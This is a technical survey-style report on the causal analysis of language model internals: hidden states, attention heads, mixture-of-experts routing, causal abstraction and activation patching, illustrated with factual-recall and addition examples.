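# Combining representation, attention and routing evidence into causal explanations of language model behaviour

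## How a transformer with experts computes its next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Many of the larger ones are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, whose layers contain small parallel networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain a network's output by the calculations inside it.

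Anyone who has a model's weights can record those calculations. Explanations mostly use three kinds of record from a forward pass, which is one run of the network on a text. Hidden states are the vectors the network computes for every token at every layer. Attention patterns are the weights it uses to bring in information from earlier tokens. The third kind, available only in MoE models, is a list of the experts that ran for each token at each layer.

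Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, open with the prompt "The capital of France is", which a model should continue with "Paris". Researchers have a fairly detailed explanation of why older models without experts do this. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, ran 225 prompts of this type through GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers. They decoded the hidden state at the last token after each layer, as though that layer were the final one. The name of the country became noticeable at layer 9 (counting from zero), and the capital overtook it at layer 10. The hidden states do not show how the country's name reached the last token. The attention patterns suggest a route, because two heads in those layers put most of their weight on the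 country's name, but they do not show how the model got from the country to its capital.

In an MoE model, the expert record narrows down where that conversion might happen, but again only partly. On facts of the same general type, Lu and colleagues found that one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B accounted for about half of the effect they could trace to its layer. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they picked out had no special role, and only the pair of experts that ran together stood out. Counting how often each expert ran would not have distinguished these cases, so Lu and colleagues had to change the experts' outputs and observe how the answer changed.

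### Logits and the logit difference

"Why Paris?" is a vague question until one says what the alternative was. The last step of a forward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of them all. Lu and colleagues measure a model's preference as the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, the foil. With Rome as the foil,

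$$\Delta = z(\text{Paris}) - z(\text{Rome}) = \ln\frac{p(\text{Paris})}{p(\text{Rome})}.$$

The second equality holds because the softmax divides both terms by the same total. A difference of 0 means the two cities are equally probable, and a difference of 2 makes Paris about 7.4 times as probable as Rome.

The experiments in later sections usually measure this logit difference. It can rise because the logit for Paris rose or because the logit for Rome fell, and a third token may have a higher logit than both. When Lu and colleagues restored the contribution of that one Qwen3 expert in runs they had deliberately damaged, the difference rose by 0.46 on average, mostly because the right token's logit rose, but the right token never became the model's top prediction.

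### The residual stream

The forward pass begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. From there on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice: once from its attention part and once from its feed-forward part (in an MoE model, from the experts). Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ for the attention output and $m_i^{(l)}$ for the feed-forward or expert output. Then

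$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the embedding and every update the layers add. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with two updates each, that makes 97 vectors in total.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences of this additive form, mainly using toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. The sum has the same form in large models. Information added to the stream stays there unless a later component adds something that cancels it. A hidden state at layer 30 may therefore hold a fact that entered at layer 3 or at layer 29, and the vector alone does not show which. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it would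 leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate of a hidden state to mean anything, which is why researchers look for directions instead.

The sum reaches all the way to the output. To get the logits, the model rescales the final hidden state (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u$ per vocabulary token. The logit difference is then

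$$\Delta = (u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot \mathrm{LN}\big(x^{(L)}\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and LN stands for the rescaling. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so each attention head and each expert gets its own share of the preference for Paris. Two qualifications apply. The rescaling depends on the whole vector, and the shares add up only if one holds the scale factor fixed at its observed value. And a share covers only what a component adds directly to the output, while the same vector also feeds every later layer.

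Sums of this kind make it unlikely that "Paris" has a single cause. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as one asking which country the Colosseum is in. They found several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct token, though some are too weak to produce the answer alone.

### Attention heads

The token "is" contains no information about France. Attention is the part of the layer that moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the stream. Each head has two parts.

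One part sets where the head takes information from. The head multiplies the hidden state of the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the hidden state of each position up to and including the current one by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The match between query and key, put through a softmax, gives the attention pattern:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

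where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The weights for one position $i$ are positive and sum to one.

The other part sets what the head copies. It turns each hidden state into a value with a matrix $W_V$, averages the values with the weights from the attention pattern, and maps the result back into the stream with an output matrix $W_O$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

In both formulas, $x$ stands for the hidden state after layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, and $W_O W_V$ affects only what those weights multiply. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore add quite different vectors to the stream. A head can also put nearly all its weight on "France" and still add almost nothing, if $W_O W_V$ maps the hidden state at that token to a short vector.

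For this reason Lv and colleagues examined the outputs of their two heads as well as the attention patterns. A head's output pointed more strongly towards the country's name when the head gave that name more weight, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90, which is decent evidence that the heads carry the name forward. But when they applied one head's $W_O W_V$ to the hidden state of a country and decoded the result, the correct capital was among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used the bare embedding of the country. So part of the step from France to Paris happened inside an attention head, and it can't be seen in the attention pattern.

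In recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, which matters for telling heads apart. Mixtral has 32 heads per layer but only eight such sets, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 32 heads and four sets. Heads that share a set use the same $W_K$ and $W_V$ and differ only in their query and output matrices.

### The router and the experts

After attention comes the part of the layer that works on each position separately. In a dense model this is one feed-forward network, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write as

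$$m = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x),$$

with $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. (Newer models add a third, gating matrix.) Every token at that layer goes through the same matrices.

An MoE layer puts $N$ such networks, usually smaller ones, in the place of the single one, along with a router. In its standard form the router is one matrix $W_R$ with a row for each expert. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, set out the calculation step by step. The router score of expert $e$ is the dot product of its row with the hidden state after attention and normalisation:

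$$s = W_R\,x, \qquad s_e = r_e \cdot x.$$

The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-$k$ selection), turns their scores into routing weights $g_e$, and adds up the weighted outputs:

$$m = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k(s)} g_e\, E_e(x).$$

Models differ in how they turn experts' scores into weights. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, so the weights sum to one. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) applies it to all the experts' scores and then keeps the selected experts' weights, which sum to less than one. Under OLMoE's rule, the score of an expert that does not run can therefore still change the layer's output. Suppose a layer runs two of four experts, whose scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Mixtral's rule gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and OLMoE's gives 0.61 and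 0.22. If the third score rises to 0.9, both rules still select the same two experts and Mixtral's weights stay the same, but OLMoE's fall to 0.57 and 0.21.

Because the scores are a linear function of the hidden state, tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and hence similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a bound to this effect and check it on five models. However, quite different hidden states can also get similar scores. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that a selected expert may output a vector close to zero, so that it adds little to the stream even when its routing weight is high.

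The proportions vary a good deal between models. The table covers four models that interpretability researchers often use. Its figures come from the Mixtral and OLMoE papers, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025).

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active per token |
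|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9 / 1.3 billion |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 47 / 13 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 30 / 3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7 / 2.4 billion |

Mixtral's router selects one of 28 possible pairs of experts at each layer. OLMoE's selects one of about 4.4 billion possible sets of eight, so a full list of selected experts is far more specific in OLMoE than in Mixtral. Newer designs allow even more combinations. The test model in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, selects six of 256 routed experts in each MoE layer.

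A shared expert runs for every token alongside the selected experts. It is meant to hold common knowledge so that the others can specialise. Developers disagree on whether it helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found slightly worse performance with one, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes slower inference and no measurable gain in quality. An explanation has to account for what a shared expert adds to the stream at every token, even though the expert never appears as a choice in the routing record.

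Load balancing is the practice of pushing the router, during training, to spread tokens evenly over the experts. The usual tool is an extra term in the training loss. In OLMoE it is

$$N\sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e,$$

where $f_e$ is the share of tokens in a batch that go to expert $e$ and $P_e$ is the routing probability that the expert receives over the batch. The term is large when a few experts collect both. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a version without it. In the first layer all tokens initially went to a single expert, a second expert later took some of them, and the rest stayed almost idle. Other developers drop the extra loss and give each expert an adjustable bias that raises or lowers its score. The 256-expert model works this way, and it also replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, a function that maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. With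 a bias in play, the product $W_R x$ alone no longer determines which experts run. Under either method, which expert a token gets depends partly on its hidden state and partly on the pressure to keep all the experts busy, and this complicates any claim about what an expert specialises in.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and a matched MoE model. The dense model had a feed-forward network with 8,192 internal units, and the MoE had 64 experts with 1,024 units each, eight of which ran for each token. A token therefore passes through 8,192 units in either model, but the MoE's router selects them from 65,536 and can change the selection with every token, whereas the dense model always uses the same ones.

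### Which record bears on which question

Hidden states show what information is present at a token, and how early. Attention patterns, together with the value and output matrices that determine what each head copies, show where information moves. The selected experts and their routing weights show which computation the layer applied to a token. These records are not independent, since the router's input is a hidden state to which attention has just added its output. In one experiment in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), suppressing a single attention head in a Qwen model cut the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54%.

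Dense models have no expert routing because their feed-forward layers apply the same matrices to every token. Six of the eight Qwen3 models are dense, as are GPT-2 and Llama-2, which much of the older work on factual recall used. Feed-forward layers matter no less for the answer in these models. In Lv and colleagues' account, a late one shifts the residual stream from "France" towards "Paris". A combined explanation of a dense model joins two kinds of evidence, hidden states and attention patterns.

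## What a causal explanation of model behaviour requires

A model's weights and activations already provide one causal explanation of the output "Paris". As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, they account for every aspect of what the network does. But for a single prompt, that explanation runs to billions of multiplications, too many for anyone to learn from. Researchers want a much shorter explanation that is still true of the network, with a few variables that a person can follow. Hidden states, attention patterns and expert selections all suggest short explanations. To find out which are true, researchers have to intervene in the network and be clear about what each kind of experiment can show.

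### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (whether A and B occur together), intervention (whether B changes when someone changes A) and counterfactuals (whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different). Evidence from one level does not settle a question at the next. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on language models, with a worked example for each.

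Their example of association is a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as its input. Suppose a linear probe on layer 12 tells positive from negative texts with 92% accuracy. Nobody has intervened on the network, so the result supports only the claim that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12. It does not support the claim that the model represents sentiment there, let alone that layer 12 computes it, because later layers may not use the information.

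One example of an intervention uses the text "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", which the model should continue with "John". A researcher also runs the model on a version with the two names swapped, then copies the output of one attention head (number 6 in layer 9) from that run into the original one. If the model's preference moves from John towards Mary, the head contributes to the choice of name under the conditions of the test. Other heads might be able to do the same job, so the result does not show that this head is "the mechanism". It also does not show that the head matters in sentences of a different form.

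The counterfactual example concerns one run in which a model continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is whether it would have answered "Rome" if the activations at layer 5 had taken the values they take for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. One infers the background conditions that produced the observed run (abduction), sets the variable to its new value (action), and computes the outcome under the same background conditions (prediction). Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching performs only the action step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional results described in counterfactual terms.

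This objection seems too strict for raw activations. As Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a network has no randomness of its own, so a given input and intervention determine all the activations and the output. The background conditions of the Eiffel Tower run are the prompt and the weights, and the researcher has both. Rerunning the model with the layer-5 values replaced therefore answers the question for that prompt. The objection has more force when the variable is a concept. Many different replacement vectors could count as the change in "What if the model had taken the tower to be in Rome?", so answering that question requires a theory of how the concept relates to the activations and of what else should stay the same. According to Joshi and colleagues, it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

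They also checked how often published claims go beyond the evidence. Among 185 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% were worded so that they could be read as stronger than the method supports. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest rate, 64% on average. Typically, a paper described a patching result as showing what a component "encodes", or called a set of components "the circuit". The overall percentage is uncertain, because a language model made the main annotations under human oversight, and seven models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was (Krippendorff's α of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The coding scheme also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim even where a paper means only that a probe can decode the property. Recoding the most conventional phrases lowered the share to 47%.

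### Mediators, direct effects and indirect effects

A mediator is an internal variable through which an input affects the output. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) organise interpretability research by the mediators researchers choose: single neurons, attention heads, whole layers, or directions that don't line up with any single neuron. They also recommend using "mechanism" more strictly than is usual in the field, to mean a causal chain from the input to the output.

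How much of an effect passes through a mediator is a matter of comparing runs. Let $x$ be the prompt about France and $x'$ the same prompt about Italy. Let $z(x)$ be the value the mediator takes by itself on input $x$, and let $m(x, z)$ be the logit difference between Paris and Rome when the input is $x$ and the mediator has the value $z$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = m(x, z(x)) - m(x', z(x')),$$
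$$\text{direct effect} = m(x, z(x')) - m(x', z(x')),$$
$$\text{indirect effect} = m(x, z(x)) - m(x, z(x')).$$

The total effect is the change in the model's output when the country in the prompt changes from Italy to France and everything inside the network changes accordingly. The direct effect is the change in output when the country changes but the mediator keeps its Italian value. The indirect effect, which is the quantity Mueller and colleagues define, is the change in output when the prompt stays on France and only the mediator changes from its Italian value to its French one. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the output for the French prompt with the Italian mediator value is added in one and subtracted in the other.

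The measured indirect effect can depend on which run is altered. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for France and −4 for Italy, a total effect of 8. Putting the Italian value of the mediator into the French run lowers the difference to 1, so the indirect effect is 3 and the direct effect is 5. Putting the French value into the Italian run could raise the difference from −4 to 2, which suggests an indirect effect of 6. Both measurements are correct. They differ because the rest of the network in the French run still processes the French input and partly compensates for the altered mediator, which does not happen in the Italian run. Researchers reporting an indirect effect therefore have to specify which run received the other run's value.

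The direct effect is the part of an effect that does not pass through the chosen mediator. If the mediator is one attention head, the direct effect includes everything that passes through the other heads. The cause can also be a component rather than the prompt. A head's direct effect is then what it adds to the logits itself, and its indirect effects pass through later layers. A head that adds nothing in favour of "Paris" can still change which experts a later router selects, and that selection is then the mediator.

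A mediator can have a large indirect effect without being informative. If the mediator is all the hidden states at one layer, at every token position, the indirect effect equals the total effect in every model and for every behaviour, because later layers receive information about the prompt only through these vectors.

### Prediction, localisation and control without explanation

A study can predict a property, find a place that matters or change the output at will, and still explain nothing.

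The standard example of prediction is BERT, a language model from 2018. A linear probe can predict a word's part of speech from BERT's hidden states with more than 97% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues report two reasons not to conclude from this that BERT uses parts of speech. First, probes of similar capacity also learned random labels with no linguistic content. Second, when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

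Localisation narrows down where to look but doesn't show what a component does. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B accounted for about half of the effect that Lu and colleagues could trace to its layer. The figure would be the same whether the expert converted the country into its capital or strengthened a representation of the capital that an earlier layer had already added to the residual stream.

Control is the easiest of the three to achieve without understanding. If one adds a large enough multiple of $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$, the difference between the two cities' unembedding vectors, to the final hidden state, the model will give Paris a higher probability than Rome after any prompt, including "The capital of Italy is". The edit provides no information about how the model finds capitals. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about steering vectors, which researchers add to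 hidden states to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse requests or write more politely. Such a vector may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

All these cases lack a statement of what the variable stands for and how the output depends on it. With such a statement, someone could predict the effect of a new intervention.

### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

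Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small, readable model is a true simplification of a large one. *Causal Abstraction* sets out the general version. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to answer the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The theory needs the network, a high-level causal model, and an alignment between them. The high-level model has a few variables and a rule for computing each from the others. The alignment assigns to each of these variables a part of the network and a function that translates the state of that part into a value of the variable.

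The small model is an exact abstraction if intervening and translating can trade places. Write $\mathcal{L}_i(b)$ for the state of the network on input $b$ under an intervention $i$, $\tau$ for the translation of states, $\delta$ for the translation of inputs, and $\omega(i)$ for the matching intervention in the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. The condition is

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_i(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

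for every input and every intervention under consideration. Agreement on ordinary inputs is not enough. The two models must also agree after someone has changed corresponding parts of both.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. An interchange intervention tests this hypothesis. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the technique to check whether representations have the causal properties of the variables aligned with them. The intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source.

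With the base input (1, 2, 3), the high-level model has $S = 3$ and outputs 6. With the source input (4, 5, 6), it has $S = 9$ and outputs 15. If $S$ takes its source value during the base run, the high-level model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether the network behaves the same way, we run it on (4, 5, 6), record the activations at the site thought to hold $S$, and write them into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

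An answer of 12 is less conclusive than it looks. Every number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so a site that holds $a + c$ or $b + c$ also gives 12. A source such as (4, 7, 4), where the three differences are unequal, separates all the cases:

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
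| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 11 |
| $c$ | 9 | 7 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 10 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 15 |

Even then, a site that holds $a$ and $b$ separately, before they are added, behaves in these swaps exactly like one that holds their sum. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether swapping some part of the site can change $a$ without changing $b$.

Real networks rarely match a small, high-level model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim for networks the size of language models as approximate abstraction.

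Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. At each of its 12 layers, they searched the residual stream for a subspace (a set of directions) that behaved like $a$, $a + b$ or another candidate quantity under interchange interventions. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11, only the full sum was left. In between, $a + b$ did better than the other two partial sums, probably because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, and $a$ and $b$ come before $c$. But all three partial sums were at most partly accurate, so the network apparently has no single stage at which it has added two numbers but not the third.

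When a model added three numbers, the hypothesis that a site holds their sum was perfectly accurate at every layer, including early layers where the model had not yet added anything. A subspace that contains all three numbers passes the test as well as one that contains their sum. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis that rules out almost nothing. Pîslar and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, assigning some inputs to a causal model with internal structure and the rest to one without it, and reporting how many inputs the structured model explains at a given accuracy.

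### What an integrated account must state

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An account that combines hidden states, attention and routing can be vague in more places than one built on a single record, so it needs to state the following.

1. The behaviour, as a contrast over a named set of inputs. "Why Paris rather than Rome, on these 200 prompts about capitals?" has an answer that one can test. With a different foil the answer may change. The components that favour Paris over Rome are probably not the ones that favour Paris over "the", since the latter only have to establish that a city's name comes next.

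2. The variables, and how one reads them. For a representation this means the layer, the token position, the direction and the method that found it. For attention it means the head, and whether the variable is its pattern or its output. In routing, the set of selected experts, their routing weights and their outputs are different variables, and "expert 14 matters" could refer to any of them. The variables also need the right grain. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to name crimson as the cause, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. An explanation that cites one exact hidden state has the same fault if thousands of nearby vectors would also have led to "Paris".

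3. The direction of each influence. The architecture settles part of this. Within a forward pass, layer 10 cannot affect layer 9, a later token cannot affect an earlier one, and a layer's attention acts before its router. It does not settle the rest. If a certain expert tends to run just before a certain head attends to "France", the expert's output may have drawn the head's attention there, or an earlier hidden state may have caused both. The account should also include whether each influence raises or lowers the logit difference.

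4. The predicted result of each intervention. The prediction in the addition example was 12, and not merely "something other than 6". It should exist before the experiment, and it should include interventions that ought to change nothing. An account that claims a head acts only through the choice of experts, for instance, predicts that changing the head will have no effect while one holds that choice fixed.

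5. How much of the behaviour the account covers. Asiaee expresses recovery as a fraction, $(g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}) / (g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}})$, where $g$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. In the invented example above, the patch that raised the difference from −4 to 2, where the clean run has 4, recovers 6/8 or 75%. Asiaee cuts the fraction off at 0 and 1, which suits the statistics but hides patches that overshoot or push the wrong way, so the raw values belong in the report too. The number of tests matters as well. By the simplest bound in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, it takes 738 independent tests to know an average recovery to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, provided one fixes the number in advance.

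6. The scope, which covers the interventions as well as the inputs. Asiaee points out that swapping each variable with a probability of 0.1 and swapping it with a probability of 0.5 test two different claims, since the latter disturbs the network far more. As for inputs, the discussion under *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a short argument that no abstraction extends beyond its tested inputs for free. Given any network that fits a high-level model on some inputs, one can construct another that behaves identically on those and differently elsewhere. Only further assumptions about what networks learn, or further tests, can rule that out.

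These requirements are demanding, and few published accounts meet all of them. But the first and the last require only careful wording, and meeting them would remove many of the overstatements that Joshi and colleagues counted.

### From "changing it matters" to "it carries the information"

Most causal claims about a component rest on one inference: changing the component changed the behaviour, so the component carries the relevant information. This inference needs more premises than people usually write down. With $C$ as the component and the country as the information, it runs as follows.

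1. Replacing the value of $C$ changed the model's preference for Paris over Rome.
2. It did so because $C$'s usual contribution was missing, and not because the replacement was a value the network never produces.
3. What mattered in $C$'s value was the part that differs between France and Italy.
4. $C$ passes that information on, as opposed to controlling how the network passes on information from elsewhere.
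5. Later layers take the information from $C$ in ordinary runs too.
6. So $C$ carries the information about the country, on these prompts.

Given enough prompts, the experiment itself establishes that the preference changed. The other premises can each fail while that one holds.

Replacing a value with zeros is the most common way to violate the second premise. The later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training, which may be enough to degrade the output and make almost any component look important. An interchange intervention is safer because it uses a value from a real run, though inserting that value into another run can still create a new combination of values.

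Suppose next that the adding network has a unit whose value is always 1, and that later layers multiply by it. Setting the unit to zero ruins every sum, but the unit can't carry information about the input because its value is the same for every input. The premise about what differs between the inputs is therefore false. An interchange intervention gives the correct result here, since the source value is also 1 and swapping it in changes nothing. The same premise fails less obviously when two prompts differ in more than the country. If the prompt about Italy is also longer or worded differently, $C$ may have responded to that.

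The fourth premise matters most for attention and routing. If a prompt mentions both France and Italy and then asks for the capital of one of them, shifting a head's attention from one name to the other may change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The attention weights specify which position the head reads from, but not which country is named there. Similarly, forcing a layer to use different experts can stop the model from answering correctly even if the router selects the same experts for France and Italy, in which case its selection cannot distinguish the two countries.

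The premise about ordinary runs fails when a patch opens a route that the model does not normally use. Later layers may respond to the country when it is patched into $C$, but get it from elsewhere in an ordinary run. Joshi and colleagues describe this as the gap between a sufficient component and a necessary one. The natural check is to remove $C$'s contribution from the clean run and see whether the preference for Paris weakens.

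That check can also miss a real contribution. Under David Lewis's definition, which Mueller and colleagues quote, an event depends causally on another only if it would not have happened without the other. Suppose two heads both move information about the country to the last token, and either is enough for the model to give its answer. Removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so by this test the answer depends on neither, although both carry the information. A null result shows only that the model does not need $C$ on these prompts. Testing whether $C$ contributed when it was present requires removing it together with whatever might replace it.

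## Activation patching and other ways to intervene

The interchange intervention in the addition example copied internal values from one run into another. Language model researchers usually call this operation activation patching. It is simple to carry out, but the resulting score depends on the prompts, the direction of the copy, the output measure and the replacement value, so it means little without those details.

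### A patch, step by step

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates patching with two prompts and three forward passes. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. "The Eiffel Tower is in" should give "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" should give "Rome". To patch a single token, one also needs to know which positions in the two prompts correspond.
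2. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store (cache) its internal values. This is the clean run, since "Paris" is the behaviour under study.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, the corrupted run, and record the logit difference between Paris and Rome.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the value at one layer and position with the cached one. The network computes everything after that point from the altered value.
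5. Compare the new logit difference with those of the two unaltered runs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other layer, position or component of interest.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery score, the fraction from the previous section, is then

$$\frac{2-(-1)}{4-(-1)} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

The patch restored 60% of the gap between the two runs, but this does not mean the component holds 60% of the information. Scores for different components need not add up to 1, so another component may also score 0.6 by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the score can become very large when its denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, is close to zero. If the clean run gives 0.2 and the corrupted run 0, a change of 0.1 in the patched run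 moves the score by 0.5.

A patch can only find components whose values differ between the two prompts, so it can miss important components whose values stay the same. Researchers can therefore choose prompts to target the part of the computation they want to study, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, if the prompt to patch into is "The Colosseum is in", values from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locate where the model keeps track of the language, and values from "The Louvre is in" locate where it processes the landmark. Researchers can also patch between a prompt that asks for the city and one that asks for the country to find what determines which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

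### Restoring a clean value and inserting a corrupted one

The example above put a clean value into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Two simple cases show why denoising and noising can give different results. Both cases involve two components, A and B, with the same logit differences as before.

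| | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 4 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| The answer requires both | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If either component is enough to produce the answer, denoising A restores the answer completely, while noising A has no effect because B still has its clean value. Only denoising can therefore find these components one at a time. If the answer requires both components, noising A breaks it, but denoising A has no effect while B remains corrupted, so only noising finds them. The second row of the table shows that denoising a component can leave the output unchanged even when the answer depends on that component. *PatchLens* doesn't account for this case when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere.

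Heimersheim and Nanda work through an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies both word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Denoising the neuron works because its cached value already includes the head's effect, even though the head itself is still corrupted in the patched run. A high denoising score for a late component may therefore reflect the effects of earlier components.

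Most real components fall between these two cases. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the disagreement, which they call the interaction. In the language of this report it is

$$\text{interaction} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{clean value in corrupted run}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted value in clean run}} + \Delta_{\text{corrupted}},$$

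and the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Suppose that noising the component from the worked example lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3. The denoising effect is 3, the noising effect is 1, and the interaction is 4 − 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. In the table, the interaction is −5 where either component is enough and 5 where the answer requires both.

The interaction is zero if the output is a linear function of the component and everything that bypasses it. Otherwise its size depends on how far the change of prompt moves both the component and the rest of the network, and on how nonlinear the later layers are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small once by each effect. When the two prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. When the corrupted prompt replaced all the names in a sentence,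 the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. With prompts that differ this much, a ranking from one direction alone is not a reliable measure of importance.

### Choices that change the result

One way to corrupt a run is to add random (Gaussian) noise to the prompt's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did in an influential 2022 study of factual recall. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than in that study, the model can still recover the right answer. They recommend using a matched prompt, which changes one property and keeps the others the same.

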